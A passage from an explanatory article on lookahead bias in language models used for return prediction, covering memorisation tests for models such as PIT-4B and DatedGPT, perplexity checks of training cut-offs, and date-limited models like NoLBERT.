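| PIT-4B | 29.6 | 32.7 | 3.37 | 3.52 |
| PIT-4B, fine-tuned | 5.9 | 9.7 | 0.86 | 1.46 |

For DatedGPT, about a seventh of the biased return disappeared in the clean test. Most of the predictive power remained, so the model was not relying mainly on remembered outcomes. ChronoGPT, a fourth and generally weaker model, did not show this inflation.

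The latest model might also be better at interpreting text in general, in which case the difference would be an imperfect measure of recall. The study therefore split the biased signal into a part that the clean signal explained and a remainder. For PIT-4B, the remainder still strongly predicted returns (40.1 basis points, *t*-statistic 10.98). Better interpretation could also contribute to this remainder, so the split does not fully separate its effect from that of recall.

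A model's stated training cut-off needs checking, because web pages and archives often contain later additions. *DatedGPT* checks cut-offs using perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a piece of text. For the model with a 2020 cut-off, perplexity rose steadily on text from after that year, as expected if the training data contained no later text.

Models trained only on text up to a cutoff date have less to learn from. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) presents a series of small models with this limitation, the earliest trained only on text up to 1999. That leaves more than two decades of later data for testing. The developers suggest estimating lookahead bias by comparing these models with ordinary ones of similar size, although such pairs also differ in training data and quality.

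*NoLBERT* (2025) applies the same idea to a text encoder, so its embeddings can go directly into a head. Its training text covers only 1976 to 1995, with 1996 reserved for validation. The 1976 start addresses a different problem, which the paper calls lookback bias. "Running a program" meant organising an event in the early 1900s and executing computer code by the end of the century, and an encoder trained on both periods may blend the two meanings. Because the training text ends in 1995, a user who wants to test predictions for 2015 has to use an encoder whose vocabulary and knowledge are 20 years old or train a new one.
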